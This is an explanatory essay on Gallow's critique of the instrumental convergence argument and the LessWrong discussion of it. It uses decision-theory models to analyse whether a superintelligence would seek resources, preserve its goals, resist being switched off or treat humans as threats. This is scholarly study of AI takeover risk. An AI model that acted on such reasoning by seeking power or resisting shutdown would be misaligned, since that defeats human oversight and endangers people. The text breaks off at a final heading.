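# J. Dmitri Gallow's "Instrumental Convergence?" post on LessWrong and the discussion under it

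## The post and the argument it questions

*Instrumental Convergence?* is a draft paper in which the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines an influential argument that superintelligent machines would probably be dangerous almost whatever they wanted. The argument relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals will probably pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Gallow posted the draft on 14 June 2023 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for people who work on or worry about AI risk. Using decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, he concluded that an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean only towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires intact or give it more choices later. He argued that these tendencies are at best weak support for a prediction of catastrophe.

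Gallow wrote the draft as a fellow of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation, while a Senior Research Fellow at the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy at Australian Catholic University. The fellowship aimed to find and clarify unclear concepts in the AI safety literature using the methods of academic philosophy, according to the Center's web page, *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*. Several fellows posted unfinished work for comment in a series, *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, and Gallow asks for feedback in an opening note. The journal Philosophical Studies published the finished paper on 6 April 2024 as *Instrumental Divergence*. Its abstract matches the draft's almost word for word, so most of what readers said in 2023 is also relevant to the published argument.

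### Bostrom's two theses

Gallow questions the argument as made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made it famous. The argument's two main premises come from Bostrom's earlier article, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

One premise is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. An agent could have all these skills and still want only to count the grains of sand on a particular beach. He allows minor exceptions: a very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also argues that the thesis would hold even if there were moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood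 them, since a machine might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand those facts fully. He adds in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, not how hard it would be to give a machine a particular goal.

The other premise is the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom argues that some things are useful for almost any goal, so we can guess that a superintelligent agent will want them even if we don't know its ultimate goals. He names five such things. The first is self-preservation, because an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists. The second is goal-content integrity, which Gallow calls desire preservation, because an agent is more likely to act on its present goals tomorrow if it still has them then. The other three are cognitive enhancement, which improves decisions of every kind; technological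 perfection, which means getting more of what one values from the same inputs; and resource acquisition, which supplies the inputs. Bostrom thinks that with mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any purpose.

He attaches conditions to nearly all of these. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of a trading partner, or to free the resources used to store them. It might prefer less knowledge if knowledge takes time to acquire and good advice is available. It would want a new technology only if the benefits outweighed the effort of obtaining it and learning to use it.

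Bostrom uses both theses in his example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Orthogonality means we can't assume that such an intelligent machine would be wise or kind. Instrumental convergence gives it reasons to interfere with people even though its goal is harmless, since more computers mean more decimals and anyone able to switch it off is a threat to the calculation. "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources," Bostrom writes. Gallow disputes the conclusion Bostrom draws in the 2014 book, that the default outcome of creating a machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe, meaning roughly the extinction or permanent ruin of humanity.

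The argument has more than two premises. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), in a series on the book, sets out a third, that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence and so be able to shape the future alone. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adds that the argument needs alignment to be difficult, meaning that it is hard to be confident before deployment that a machine has the goals its makers intended. Gallow remarks in a footnote that Bostrom never formulates the argument carefully and hedges most of it, writing only that "we can begin to see the outlines of an argument". The version Gallow examines is thus partly a reconstruction. It is a fair one, since neither a decisive advantage nor a strange goal would give much reason to expect disaster by default without some claim about what superintelligent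 agents are likely to do.

### Valuable to have and rational to pursue

In his official statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom says that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow separates the two claims using the example of Sia, an imagined superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. The first, which Gallow calls the "convergent instrumental value thesis", is that power, technology and resources would probably be valuable for Sia to have. The second, which Gallow calls the "instrumental convergence thesis", is that it would probably be rational for Sia to pursue them. Predictions of doom depend on the second thesis because they are predictions about how an agent will behave.

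That claim does not follow from the other. Being a billionaire might well help with Gallow's ends, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to secure, even apart from the chance of failing. For example, suppose a fortune is worth 100 units to someone, a serious attempt succeeds one time in a hundred, and the attempt uses up free time worth 5 units. The expected value of trying is 0.01 × 100 − 5 = −4, so trying would be a mistake even though the fortune would be very good to have.

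Gallow thinks casual talk of incentives hides this gap. When people say that a superintelligence "will be incentivised" to gain resources, they may mean that it would benefit from having them or that it would be rational to pursue them. Speakers tend to defend the first, weaker claim and then draw conclusions from the second.

The modest claim can even become trivial. If power just means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, then power is valuable to have, but Gallow points out that the same is true of birthday candles that come without drawbacks, and nobody expects AIs to seek those. If power means having more options, the claim is no longer trivial and may be false, because more options take longer to consider and may make others resentful. Tarsney answers the charge of triviality with a definition that does not depend on the agent's goals: one position gives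 more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, and some besides. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose the position with more power. He admits that the proof is elementary, but it implies, as the candle example does not, that such an agent may accept some loss or risk to reach that position. He also concedes that real options can rarely be ranked this way, because most actions close off something that another would have left open. His result gives the value claim some content, but it does not close the gap Gallow identified between power being valuable and agents pursuing it.

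Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, credits Gallow among others with the distinction and renames the two claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Thorstad's example is a bank robbery. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Greater ability might remove the long odds and lost time that deter the would-be billionaire, but Thorstad would decline even if success were assured. He also argues that a prediction of catastrophe needs more than Goal Pursuit, because agents must be likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and most people who want a monthly salary do not want that.

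### Do the costs shrink for a superintelligence?

An obvious reply is that a superintelligence, unlike a philosopher, could get rich in an afternoon, so the costs that hold people back would hardly matter to it. Gallow had heard this reply in conversation and answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so saying that the costs will be low for Sia assumes something about Sia's desires. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should distrust such assumptions, however natural they seem to humans.

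The answer is partly right. How much an agent minds doing something does depend on its desires, and greater intelligence gives no reason to expect it to mind less. But the time and energy that a project takes, and its chance of failure, depend largely on what the agent is able to do. Gallow's own list of things that bear on rational pursuit includes the probability of success. Bostrom points out that once a civilisation can build self-replicating space probes, it can reach much of the observable universe with a single successful launch. In the invented example above, if the chance of success rises to 90 per cent and the lost time falls to a tenth of a unit, the expected value rises from −4 to 89.9, though the agent's desires stay the same. If the same agent also has an aversion worth 200 units to what the project involves, the total is about −110, and more skill at the project would not make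 it positive.

Tarsney notes that if we know nothing of an agent's basic preferences, a built-in dislike of seeking power is no more likely than a built-in liking for it. The two possibilities offset each other, so any practical advantage makes the agent more likely than not to seek power. Ignorance about Sia's aversions therefore doesn't automatically favour Gallow's side. Suppose the agent's attitude to the act itself follows a bell curve centred on zero. If the practical gain is a tenth of the curve's standard deviation, the agent seeks power with a probability of about 54 per cent. If the gain is twice the standard deviation, the probability is about 98 per cent. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents who maximise expected utility, unless seeking it has very large drawbacks or their prospects without it are already very good. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict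 rather little in a world with many rivals, where no one can hope for so much power.

Bostrom considers costs more carefully than his one-sentence thesis suggests. He says that even an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources for ever to recheck its count, but only "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". He also says that an unrivalled superintelligence might leave a technology undeveloped because one of its final values forbids it. So the reply that costs shrink makes pursuit more likely for agents whose only obstacles are practical, but it doesn't establish that most possible agents are like that. Gallow's case doesn't depend on this point, because the rest of the post tests the claim about pursuit directly.

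### What Gallow grants

Gallow first grants, for the sake of argument, that Sia has desires and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires unless someone designs them carefully.

Gallow gives a reason to doubt each assumption. Sia might play chess, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of it, much as existing technology performs tasks but wants things only in a loose, metaphorical sense. And if people train Sia for a task, a desire to perform that task seems more likely than any other. Gallow calls these "both fair concerns" but sets them aside. The second became one of the main complaints in the comments.

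Treating a superintelligence's goals as a random draw goes well beyond the orthogonality thesis, which is only the claim that strange combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Possible goals need not be equally likely, and Bostrom himself names two ways to predict a superintelligence's goals without relying on convergence: its designers may succeed in building in the goal they chose, or it may inherit its motives from a copied human brain. Still, conceding the random draw suits Gallow's purpose, because people who fear the default outcome often picture a vast space of possible minds with humanity in one small corner, and a random draw is a natural way to make that picture precise. But Gallow's results apply to a real machine only to the extent that its goals resemble such a draw.

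### Worlds and desire functions

To draw Sia's desires at random, Gallow first defines the space of all possible desires in terms of worlds. A world is a complete way things could turn out, and Gallow explains in a reply to a commenter that it includes all of history, from the beginning of time to the end, and every region of space. A desire function D gives each world W a number, D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies Sia's desires. The space of all possible desires is the set of all such functions. Worlds in which Sia dies early or never exists also get numbers, since humans can wish never to have been born and Gallow sees no reason why Sia couldn't have such desires too.

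In one of Gallow's examples, the agent, Sia, wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. A suitable desire function scores each world at −1 per minute you wait. If Sia walks straight to the shop and back in 20 minutes, that world scores −20. If Sia first spends a day inventing a faster vehicle and then makes the trip in 5 minutes, it scores −1,445. Enhancing its own mind, hoarding resources or using your atoms for something else would make you wait longer, so an instrumentally rational Sia does none of these.

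Gallow's counterexample for self-preservation is an agent whose only aim is to end its own existence. The milk example would not easily have worked here, because an agent destroyed on the way to the shop delivers nothing. For desire preservation, Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing either button turns the agent into one that wants only to press the other. The agent therefore serves its current goal by pressing the left button, but loses that goal by doing so.

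These cases show that some desires in some situations give no reason to seek the things on Bostrom's list. As Gallow says, a defender of the thesis can accept all of them, because the thesis is about what is likely. The milk errand is also unusually short, and Bostrom's argument for self-preservation was about goals that extend some way into the future. We need a probability distribution over desire functions to determine whether such desires are rare or typical of the whole space.

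## Gallow's argument from random desires

### Random sampling and expected utility

Gallow makes our ignorance of Sia's desires precise by putting three conditions on the probabilities we assign to them. First, every world must have the same expected value, which he calls μ, so we have no reason to expect Sia to like one world better than another. Second, the probabilities must be symmetric around μ, so a world is as likely to score 10 points above it as 10 points below. Third, the values must be independent, so learning how much Sia likes some worlds doesn't change the probabilities for the others. Several commenters thought this third condition unrealistic. Gallow calls desires that meet all three conditions "sampled randomly". In his appendix, he adds a technical requirement that gives exact ties a probability of zero.

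Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the worlds the act might lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

Here P_A(W) is the probability Sia gives to world W supposing it performs act A, and the sum runs over all worlds. If an act leads to a world scoring 10 with probability 0.7 and one scoring −20 with probability 0.3, its expected utility is 7 − 6 = 1. Evidential decision theorists take P_A(W) to be the probability of W given the news that Sia does A, while causal decision theorists take it to be how likely A is to bring W about. Gallow's results hold on either reading.

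Gallow doesn't assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face, because he knows of no natural way to do so. Some of his results therefore hold for every decision, while others depend on the particular decision he describes.

Gallow begins with two claims about which desires are possible. Proposition 1 is that whenever two acts, A and B, differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many desire functions favour A and infinitely many favour B. To prove it, he takes a set of worlds that A makes more likely than B does, and gives those worlds a higher score than all the rest. Any two different numbers can serve as the scores, so there are infinitely many such functions.

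Proposition 2 is the stronger claim that, for any act, infinitely many desire functions make that act better than every alternative. It requires what Gallow calls a grand world decision, in which no world could result from more than one of the available acts, so the agent can care about the act itself. The proof assigns every world in which Sia does the act a higher value than every other world. The result can fail if the descriptions of the worlds omit what Sia did. Suppose Sia can choose any world with certainty or take a gamble that might produce any of them. No desires make the gamble better than all the certain acts, because the act that produces Sia's favourite world is always at least as good. If the descriptions also include the choice, Sia might prefer the gamble because Sia likes not knowing what the future holds.

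Gallow thinks real decisions are grand ones. Suppose Sia most wants to calculate the digits of pi, and can either keep calculating or stop to use humanity's atoms for something else. Sia might prefer not to interrupt the calculation. A model whose worlds left out Sia's own acts would rule out that preference from the start.

### How likely each act is to win

Like the milk errand, these two propositions do not bear on the instrumental convergence thesis. The first that does is Proposition 3. According to Proposition 3, if Sia's desires are sampled randomly, they are exactly as likely to favour A over B as B over A, whatever the two acts are.

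The proof depends on symmetry. A's lead over B in expected utility is a weighted sum of the scores of all the worlds, where each weight is the probability of that world under A minus its probability under B. Flipping every score around μ, so that 10 above becomes 10 below, gives B the same lead that A had. The flipped desires are just as probable as the originals, because each world's score is distributed symmetrically around μ and independently of the others. So every set of desires that favours A has an equally probable counterpart that favours B. Gallow's appendix establishes the same symmetry with characteristic functions.

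Most of Gallow's negative conclusion depends on this proposition. If Sia must choose whether to acquire some resources, and the decision doesn't affect any later choices, the chance that it acquires them is 50 per cent. This holds however useful the resources would be, since Sia is as likely to dislike what they would bring about as to like it.

With three or more acts, even if each act has a 50% chance of being preferred to any other, the acts may not be equally likely to come first overall. Gallow says Sia is biased towards an act if the probability of choosing it from n acts is above 1/n. To find such biases, he also assumes that the value of every world follows the same bell curve. Proposition 4 is that, under this assumption, Sia is more likely to choose an act in a grand world decision the less that act leaves to chance.

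He measures this by squaring the probability an act gives to each world, adding the squares and taking the square root. The result is proportional to the spread of the act's expected utility, meaning how far it is likely to fall from μ. It is 1 for an act with a certain outcome, √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, for a fifty-fifty act, and 0.5 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. When an act's expected utility averages over several worlds, high and low utilities can cancel, which pulls the average towards μ. An act usually needs an unusually high expected utility to beat several rivals, and an act with a wide spread gets one more often. It also gets unusually low ones more often, so it is also the most likely to come last. The proof in the appendix writes the chance that A comes first as an integral in which A's spread, divided by each rival's, determines the chance of beating that rival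 at any given score. Increasing A's spread increases the whole integral.

Gallow illustrates the effect with three acts that Sia chooses with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He doesn't give their spreads, but the three acts just described, with spreads of 1, 0.71 and 0.5, produce the same percentages. The effect can be much larger. If one act has a certain outcome and nine others each spread their probability over a vast number of worlds, the nine all end up very close to μ. Sia then chooses the certain act almost half the time, compared with 10 per cent if all ten acts were equally likely.

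Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources or inventing technology generally leaves less to chance. Sia might well leave more to chance by enhancing its own mind, because it can't know what it would choose afterwards. If Sia is very disruptive, even staying alive might make history less predictable than dying would.

By Proposition 5, Sia has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of choosing any given act A in a grand world decision with n acts. The worst case is an act with almost no spread, whose expected utility is always near μ. Sia chooses it only if every other act's expected utility is below μ, and each is below μ half the time. The chance is therefore ½ × ½ = 25 per cent with three acts, 12.5 per cent with four, and about 0.2 per cent with ten. The general proof multiplies A's chances of beating each rival in turn. The first is one half by Proposition 3, and each later one is at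 least that high because beating one rival never makes A less likely to beat the next.

### Decisions with several stages

Most of the things on Bostrom's list are useful because of what an agent can do with them later, so decisions made in stages matter more to his thesis than single choices. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make such decisions. A resolute chooser picks the best contingency plan at the start, specifying what it will do in each situation it may reach, and keeps to it. A sophisticated chooser, the more orthodox kind, predicts what its later self will choose and takes that into account when deciding now.

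Gallow distinguishes sophisticated from resolute agents with a puzzle about Sia, an agent that wants only paperclips. An infallible predictor has already given Sia 100 paperclips if it foresaw that Sia would hand over one at the second stage, and none otherwise. At the first stage, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. A sophisticated Sia that treats its own choices as evidence will do so. It knows that if it learned the prediction, it would keep the single paperclip, so the predictor would have foreseen this and given it nothing. By giving up the 90, it expects to finish with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. A resolute Sia keeps the 90, hands over the one as planned and finishes with 99. An agent that can bind its future self, like Ulysses at the mast, would act as a resolute one does.

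A resolute Sia makes a single choice of plan for the whole sequence of decisions, so Gallow applies Propositions 3 to 5 directly to plans. One commenter argued that comparing whole plans is the wrong test, because convergence is about early steps that many plans share.

Gallow does find a bias of that kind in an example where Sia is offered a prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. Suppose there are ten prizes and Sia must take the tenth if it has refused the others. There are then ten plans, each leading to one known prize, so none leaves more to chance than another. Nine of them begin with waiting, so if each plan is equally likely to be the best, Sia waits on the first day in 9 cases out of 10. A sophisticated Sia is equally likely to wait, but it decides by comparing the first prize with the best of the nine it could still take. The first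 prize is better than any particular one of the others half the time, but better than all nine only one time in ten.

Gallow gives no figure for ten prizes, but this one follows from his assumptions if every world's value has the same distribution. His bell-curve version includes that condition, but his three basic assumptions don't, and alone they imply only that Sia waits at least half the time. The figure also follows without independence from Tarsney's assumption that swapping values between outcomes never changes the probability of a desire function, which gives each prize an equal chance of being the best.

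The bias towards keeping desires works in much the same way. In Gallow's example, Sia can keep its present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new ones that will certainly lead it to choose a. If Sia cares only about which of the two it gets, keeping its desires is never worse, and it is better when Sia prefers b. Gallow then lets Sia care about the change itself. Sia can reach three worlds: keep its desires and get a, keep them and get b, or change them and get a. It can't change them and get b, because the new desires would choose a. If all three worlds are equally likely to be the best by Sia's present desires, keeping those desires is the better choice in 2 cases out of 3. This figure again follows from Gallow's assumptions and requires identical distributions.

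Sia is less likely to choose to change its desires here because doing so removes one of its options. With ten prizes instead of two, Sia would choose to keep its desires in 10 cases out of 11. But if Sia were resolute and could stick to a plan of choosing b even after its desires had changed, it could reach all four worlds, and keeping its desires would no longer have an advantage. Gallow claims only that desire preservation is more likely than change "in a great many decisions".

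### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Both Bostrom and Gallow assume that an agent judges a change in its goals by the goals it has now. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. Arguments for convergence use only means-rationality. An agent that drops a goal becomes worse at achieving it, but by the time it fails, it no longer has the goal. They argue that the agent therefore never neglects a means required by a goal it has at the time. They don't predict that machines will give up their goals. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, Southan accepts that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational, and claims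 only that dropping it isn't irrational.

The main reply comes from a critic in the thread on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, who adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. Southan and his co-authors say Marian is not irrational if she leaves the button alone, since on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic answers that she is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting it painted.

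The paper addresses a version of this, which it calls the delay objection, by arguing that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have by the time it fails. The critic thinks this confuses failing to achieve a goal with neglecting a necessary means to it. Failure alone doesn't make an agent irrational, since anyone can be unlucky. But it is irrational to neglect a necessary means to a goal one has, and Marian neglects such a means while she still has the goal.

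The reply is convincing for the kind of agent Gallow describes. His desire function scores whole histories, including what happens after the agent's desires change, so a world with an unfinished wall keeps its low score even if Marian no longer minds. Other commenters pointed out that an agent could instead score each moment by the goal it has at that moment. That agent would not have this reason to protect its present goal, and one commenter noted that it would want to switch at once to goals that were very easy to achieve. Southan denies that his argument is only about such agents. He also says that *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* has a narrow target, and that a superintelligence might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

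### Other agents, survival and resources

A commenter on the 2023 post, who had read only the abstract, asked whether the biases Gallow describes bring back the conclusions he rejects. The commenter suggested that an agent that prefers to leave less to chance would be inclined to eliminate other agents, because they make the world harder to predict. They also suggested that a preference for having more choices would strongly favour staying alive and gathering resources.

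Gallow gave a four-part answer to the question about other agents. First, a bias is only a probability above 1/n, so even if the reader were right, Sia would still be very unlikely to take steps to eliminate anyone. The paper compares this with asking someone to pick a number between one and a billion. People like round numbers, so 500,000,000 is a likelier answer than 456,034, but still very unlikely. Second, an act leaves less to chance only if it makes the whole of history more predictable. Third, a world without people might be predictable while the attempt to remove them was not, because the plan would depend on how people reacted at each stage. Fourth, the biases might conflict, since other agents tend to force more decisions on Sia and a future without them might contain fewer choices.

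The first part of this answer is weaker than it looks, because a bias in Gallow's sense can be large. In the game with ten prizes, Sia is nine times as likely to wait as to take the first prize. The third part is better, but the relevant probabilities are Sia's own, and an attack would leave less to chance if Sia could forecast human reactions well.

Gallow answered the question about survival with an example from the paper. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, and all the others start with roulette, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan would probably play. Preferring choices that may lead to more choices is therefore different from preferring to stay alive.

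Counting plans exaggerates the effect, because the plans that involve roulette also leave more to chance. If Sia may play at most twice, two of the three plans begin with roulette, which suggests a 67 per cent probability that Sia plays. Drawing the worlds' values from the same bell curve gives about 64 per cent. As the limit on rounds rises, the probability levels off at about 76 per cent. So Gallow's conclusion that a Sia with random desires would probably risk its life still holds.

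The reader was not persuaded and suspected that the models didn't correspond to reality. The reader suggested checking whether the models could correctly "postdict" the behaviour of real people or agents known to act in instrumentally rational ways. Gallow answered that his account of rationality was standard expected utility theory. He said the place to object was his probability distribution over desires, and asked what a better one would be. When another commenter said that other agents aren't random and often behave predictably, the reader agreed but argued that having fewer of them would still make the world more predictable. The reader added that this was the weaker of the two problems, and asked again about survival and resources.

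The repeated question was fair. In the roulette game, Sia gets its extra choices only by risking death, and the safe option ends the game. In many ordinary decisions, dying is what leaves an agent with no further choices, and resources often let it do things it otherwise couldn't. Gallow accepts that the bias he finds towards more choices may overlap with survival and power in particular decisions, but without probabilities over decisions he can't say how often. Thorstad applies his own point about the degree of pursuit to this bias too, noting that people also like to keep their options open but will seldom do whatever it takes to keep them open.

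Another reader asked whether preserving a goal normally requires surviving, since an agent that dies has had its goal "reassigned from X to nil". Gallow agreed that a dead agent has not retained its desires, but pointed out that it has not changed them either. He had found only that Sia is somewhat more likely not to want its desires changed. Sia's goal might also be achieved even if Sia does not survive.

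The distinction is sound, but the reasoning behind Gallow's result applies to death as well. Suppose Sia can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one world, or stay on and choose between a and b. It again compares one world with the better of two, and under the same assumptions it stays on in 2 cases out of 3.

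## Objections to the mathematical model

### Whole plans and first steps

The longest exchange under the post began with a commenter who said that Gallow's main conclusion didn't follow from his models. Technology and resources matter because they put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later, and the commenter could find no act in the draft that did this. Under Proposition 3, random desires are as likely to favour one act as another, but the model behind it covers only a single choice, so the agent has no later choice in which to use a better position. The commenter also thought the paperclip puzzle was unnecessary because they expected convergence under any decision theory.

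The commenter proposed a richer model. The world is a list of 1,000 numbers, and Sia acts on it for 1,000,000 steps. Ordinary acts make small edits to the numbers. Other acts stand for items on Bostrom's list. Cognitive enhancement lets Sia predict the effects of its acts more precisely, new technology makes later edits larger or different in kind, and stored resources give Sia more control later. A random function scores every course the numbers could take. The commenter thought it clear that under most such functions Sia would gather power early and use it afterwards.

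Gallow replied that he wanted to prove things about every decision Sia could face, not to model a particular one. He had used the paperclip puzzle only to explain the difference between resolute and sophisticated choosers. He was "not at all confident" about what random desires would lead to in the commenter's world, and was sure only that Proposition 3 held for any two contingency plans of a resolute Sia. He saw two opposing biases and had no idea which would be stronger. A step that opens up more choices appears in more plans, but those plans also leave more to chance.

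The commenter then compared plan A, a million small edits, with plan B, one improvement in technology followed by 999,999 larger edits. Proposition 3 correctly implies that Sia is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. But the instrumental convergence thesis is about how often the best of all the plans begins with a step such as improving technology. The best plan could begin that way for almost every desire function, even if Sia were equally likely to prefer either of any two particular plans. The commenter traced the mistake to Gallow's definition of a bias as a better than 1/n chance of choosing an act from a menu of n acts. If each "act" is a plan a million steps long, n is the number of plans, but the commenter thought it should be the number of first steps.

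The commenter is right about the logic. Gallow himself counts first steps in the game with ten prizes, where most plans begin with waiting, but elsewhere he compares whole plans. When another reader asked whether nearly every goal except suicide gives an agent a reason to preserve itself, Gallow answered that, given any self-preserving plan and any other plan, Sia's desires are equally likely to favour either one. That is true, but if nine of ten equally likely plans keep Sia alive, Sia stays alive 90 per cent of the time.

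A third reader, who had found the draft hard to follow, named Proposition 3 as one of the first places where something seemed wrong, and wondered whether the result depended largely on Sia's uncertainty about the world. It depends on the symmetry of the desires, not on her uncertainty, since it holds even if Sia knows exactly what every act would bring about. The result seems wrong mainly if one reads it as a claim about first steps.

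The same confusion affects how much the draft can claim. In the introduction, Gallow says we shouldn't give better than even odds to Sia promoting its survival, cognitive abilities, technology or resources. In the closing summary, he says only that, for most of these means, "there are decisions" in which Sia is no more likely to pursue them than not. A one-off choice between two acts is enough to prove the claim in the summary. But the claim in the introduction also covers decisions in which the benefits come later, and Proposition 3 doesn't settle those. Gallow did not answer the commenter's last point in the thread.

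### Similar worlds and similar values

Several readers objected to the third sampling condition, which makes Sia's desire for each world independent of its desires for the others. One said that worlds with shared features should not have independent values. Another agreed and suggested using a Gaussian process instead, a way to draw random functions while controlling how strongly the values at nearby points are correlated. A third accepted Gallow's conclusion but thought his argument for it was poor, partly because we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly.

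Gallow's own examples support these objections. The agent that wants milk as soon as possible scores a world lower for every extra minute of waiting. If Sia's scores for ten possible waiting times are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that they come out in order from the shortest wait to the longest is one in 3,628,800. With twenty waiting times, it is less than one in two quintillion. A desire for paperclips or digits of pi has the same kind of pattern, so Gallow's distribution makes the goals people usually discuss extremely improbable.

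In Gallow's defence, he chose his conditions so as not to favour some kinds of desire over others, and anyone who uses a Gaussian process must decide which worlds are similar. The orthogonality thesis gives no guidance on this. Two histories that each end with a million paperclips are alike for an agent that counts paperclips, but perhaps not for one that cares about their colour. But independence isn't neutral either, because with many worlds it makes it nearly certain that Sia's desires follow no simple pattern. That is a strong assumption about an agent whose desires we know nothing about.

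One reader raised a more basic doubt about whether any probability distribution meets the conditions if the sets of possible desires and worlds are unbounded. Gallow assumes a finite number of worlds, and drawing each world's score independently from the same bell curve, as he does for Proposition 4, meets all three conditions. The scores can be as large as you like, since a bell curve covers the whole number line and its total probability is still one. A uniform distribution over all numbers is impossible, but Gallow doesn't need one. Independent draws are also possible for infinitely many worlds, although his proofs cover only the finite case.

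### A world with three steps

A much smaller version of the commenter's world shows how the two objections are connected. Sia starts with a total of zero and acts three times. Each time, it can raise the total by 0.01, lower it by 0.01 or improve its technology. Improving the technology leaves the total unchanged but makes every later increase or decrease 0.1 instead of 0.01. A second improvement has no effect. Sia always has three options and knows what each will do, which removes the two biases Gallow describes in his reply, as the commenter suggested doing in the full-sized world.

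There are 27 possible histories, nine for each first act. If the value of each history is an independent draw from the same distribution, all 27 are equally likely to be the best. Each first act is therefore best in one third of cases, and improving technology has no advantage. This remains true if Sia cares only about the total after each step and not about its own acts, because no two histories have the same sequence of totals.

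Now suppose that Sia's desire rises or falls steadily with the final total, and that the two directions are equally likely. If Sia wants a high total, it should improve first and then make two large edits, for a total of 0.2. It can reach at most 0.11 if it waits until the second step to improve, and at most 0.03 if it never improves. If Sia wants a low total, the figures are the same with a minus sign, so improving first is best in both cases.

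Proposition 3 still holds for these desires. The plan "improve, up, up" beats "up, up, up" when Sia wants a high total and loses to it when Sia wants a low one, so each plan wins half the time. But the best plan overall always begins with improving, as the commenter said was possible.

Caring only about the final total doesn't by itself make improving first Sia's best choice. If the values of the 15 possible final totals are independent, improving first is best only about 29 per cent of the time, counting ties equally, because Sia can still reach seven different totals after a small edit but only five after improving. Large edits help when Sia values distance, but here a total's value doesn't depend on distance.

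Even when nearby totals have similar values, the size of the effect can vary widely. Suppose Sia wants to finish as close as possible to some target. Improving its technology first is valuable mainly when the target is well beyond what it can currently reach. For a target of 0.03 it should start with a small edit, and for any target above 0.155 it should improve first. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, improving first is best about 86 per cent of the time. If the range is narrowed to between −0.2 and 0.2, this falls to about 28 per cent. On average these desires slightly favour totals near zero, so they also break Gallow's first condition.

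The advantage of larger edits depends a great deal on the distribution over desires, whereas the commenter said in a footnote that it does "depend a little". In the full-sized world, Sia has 2,001 possible acts, since it can raise or lower any of 1,000 numbers or improve its technology. If every history has an independent value from the same distribution, Sia improves its technology first in about one case in 2,001. If Sia wants one of the numbers to be as high as possible at the end, it always improves its technology first, because it can then raise the number to nearly 100,000, compared with 10,000 using small edits alone. The commenter had called for a Gaussian process "or any other high entropy distribution", meaning one that assumes as little as possible, and described these desires as similar to Gallow's. But desires as patternless as Gallow's would not produce the convergence the commenter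 argued for. The objection about first steps shows that Gallow's proof leaves room for convergence, and the objection about similar worlds gives a reason to expect it.

### Which results need independence

Gallow's proof of Proposition 3 assumes that the scores are independent, but the result holds without that assumption. The argument from flipping every score around the average works as long as the flipped desires are as probable as the originals, however strongly the scores depend on one another. Steady desires meet this condition because a liking for high totals is as probable as an equally strong liking for low ones.

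Proposition 5, which gives every act a minimum chance of being chosen, fails without the third condition. Suppose Sia can choose between three acts, which yield 1, 2 and 3 units of something. It is equally likely to want more of the thing or less of it, and its desire rises or falls steadily with the amount. Sia takes 3 if it wants more and 1 if it wants less, so the chance that it takes 2 is zero, while Gallow's minimum for three acts is 25 per cent. The example meets the other two conditions, because every outcome has the same expected value and a symmetric distribution.

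The proof relies on the claim that beating one rival never makes an act less likely to beat the next. This fails when Sia's desires are steady, because if she prefers 2 to 1, she wants more and is certain to prefer 3 to 2. Gallow took Proposition 5 to mean that we should always give some probability to any particular choice in a grand world decision. That may not hold if desires have a pattern, and in this example the moderate choice, 2, has zero probability.

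### Convergence defined by later options

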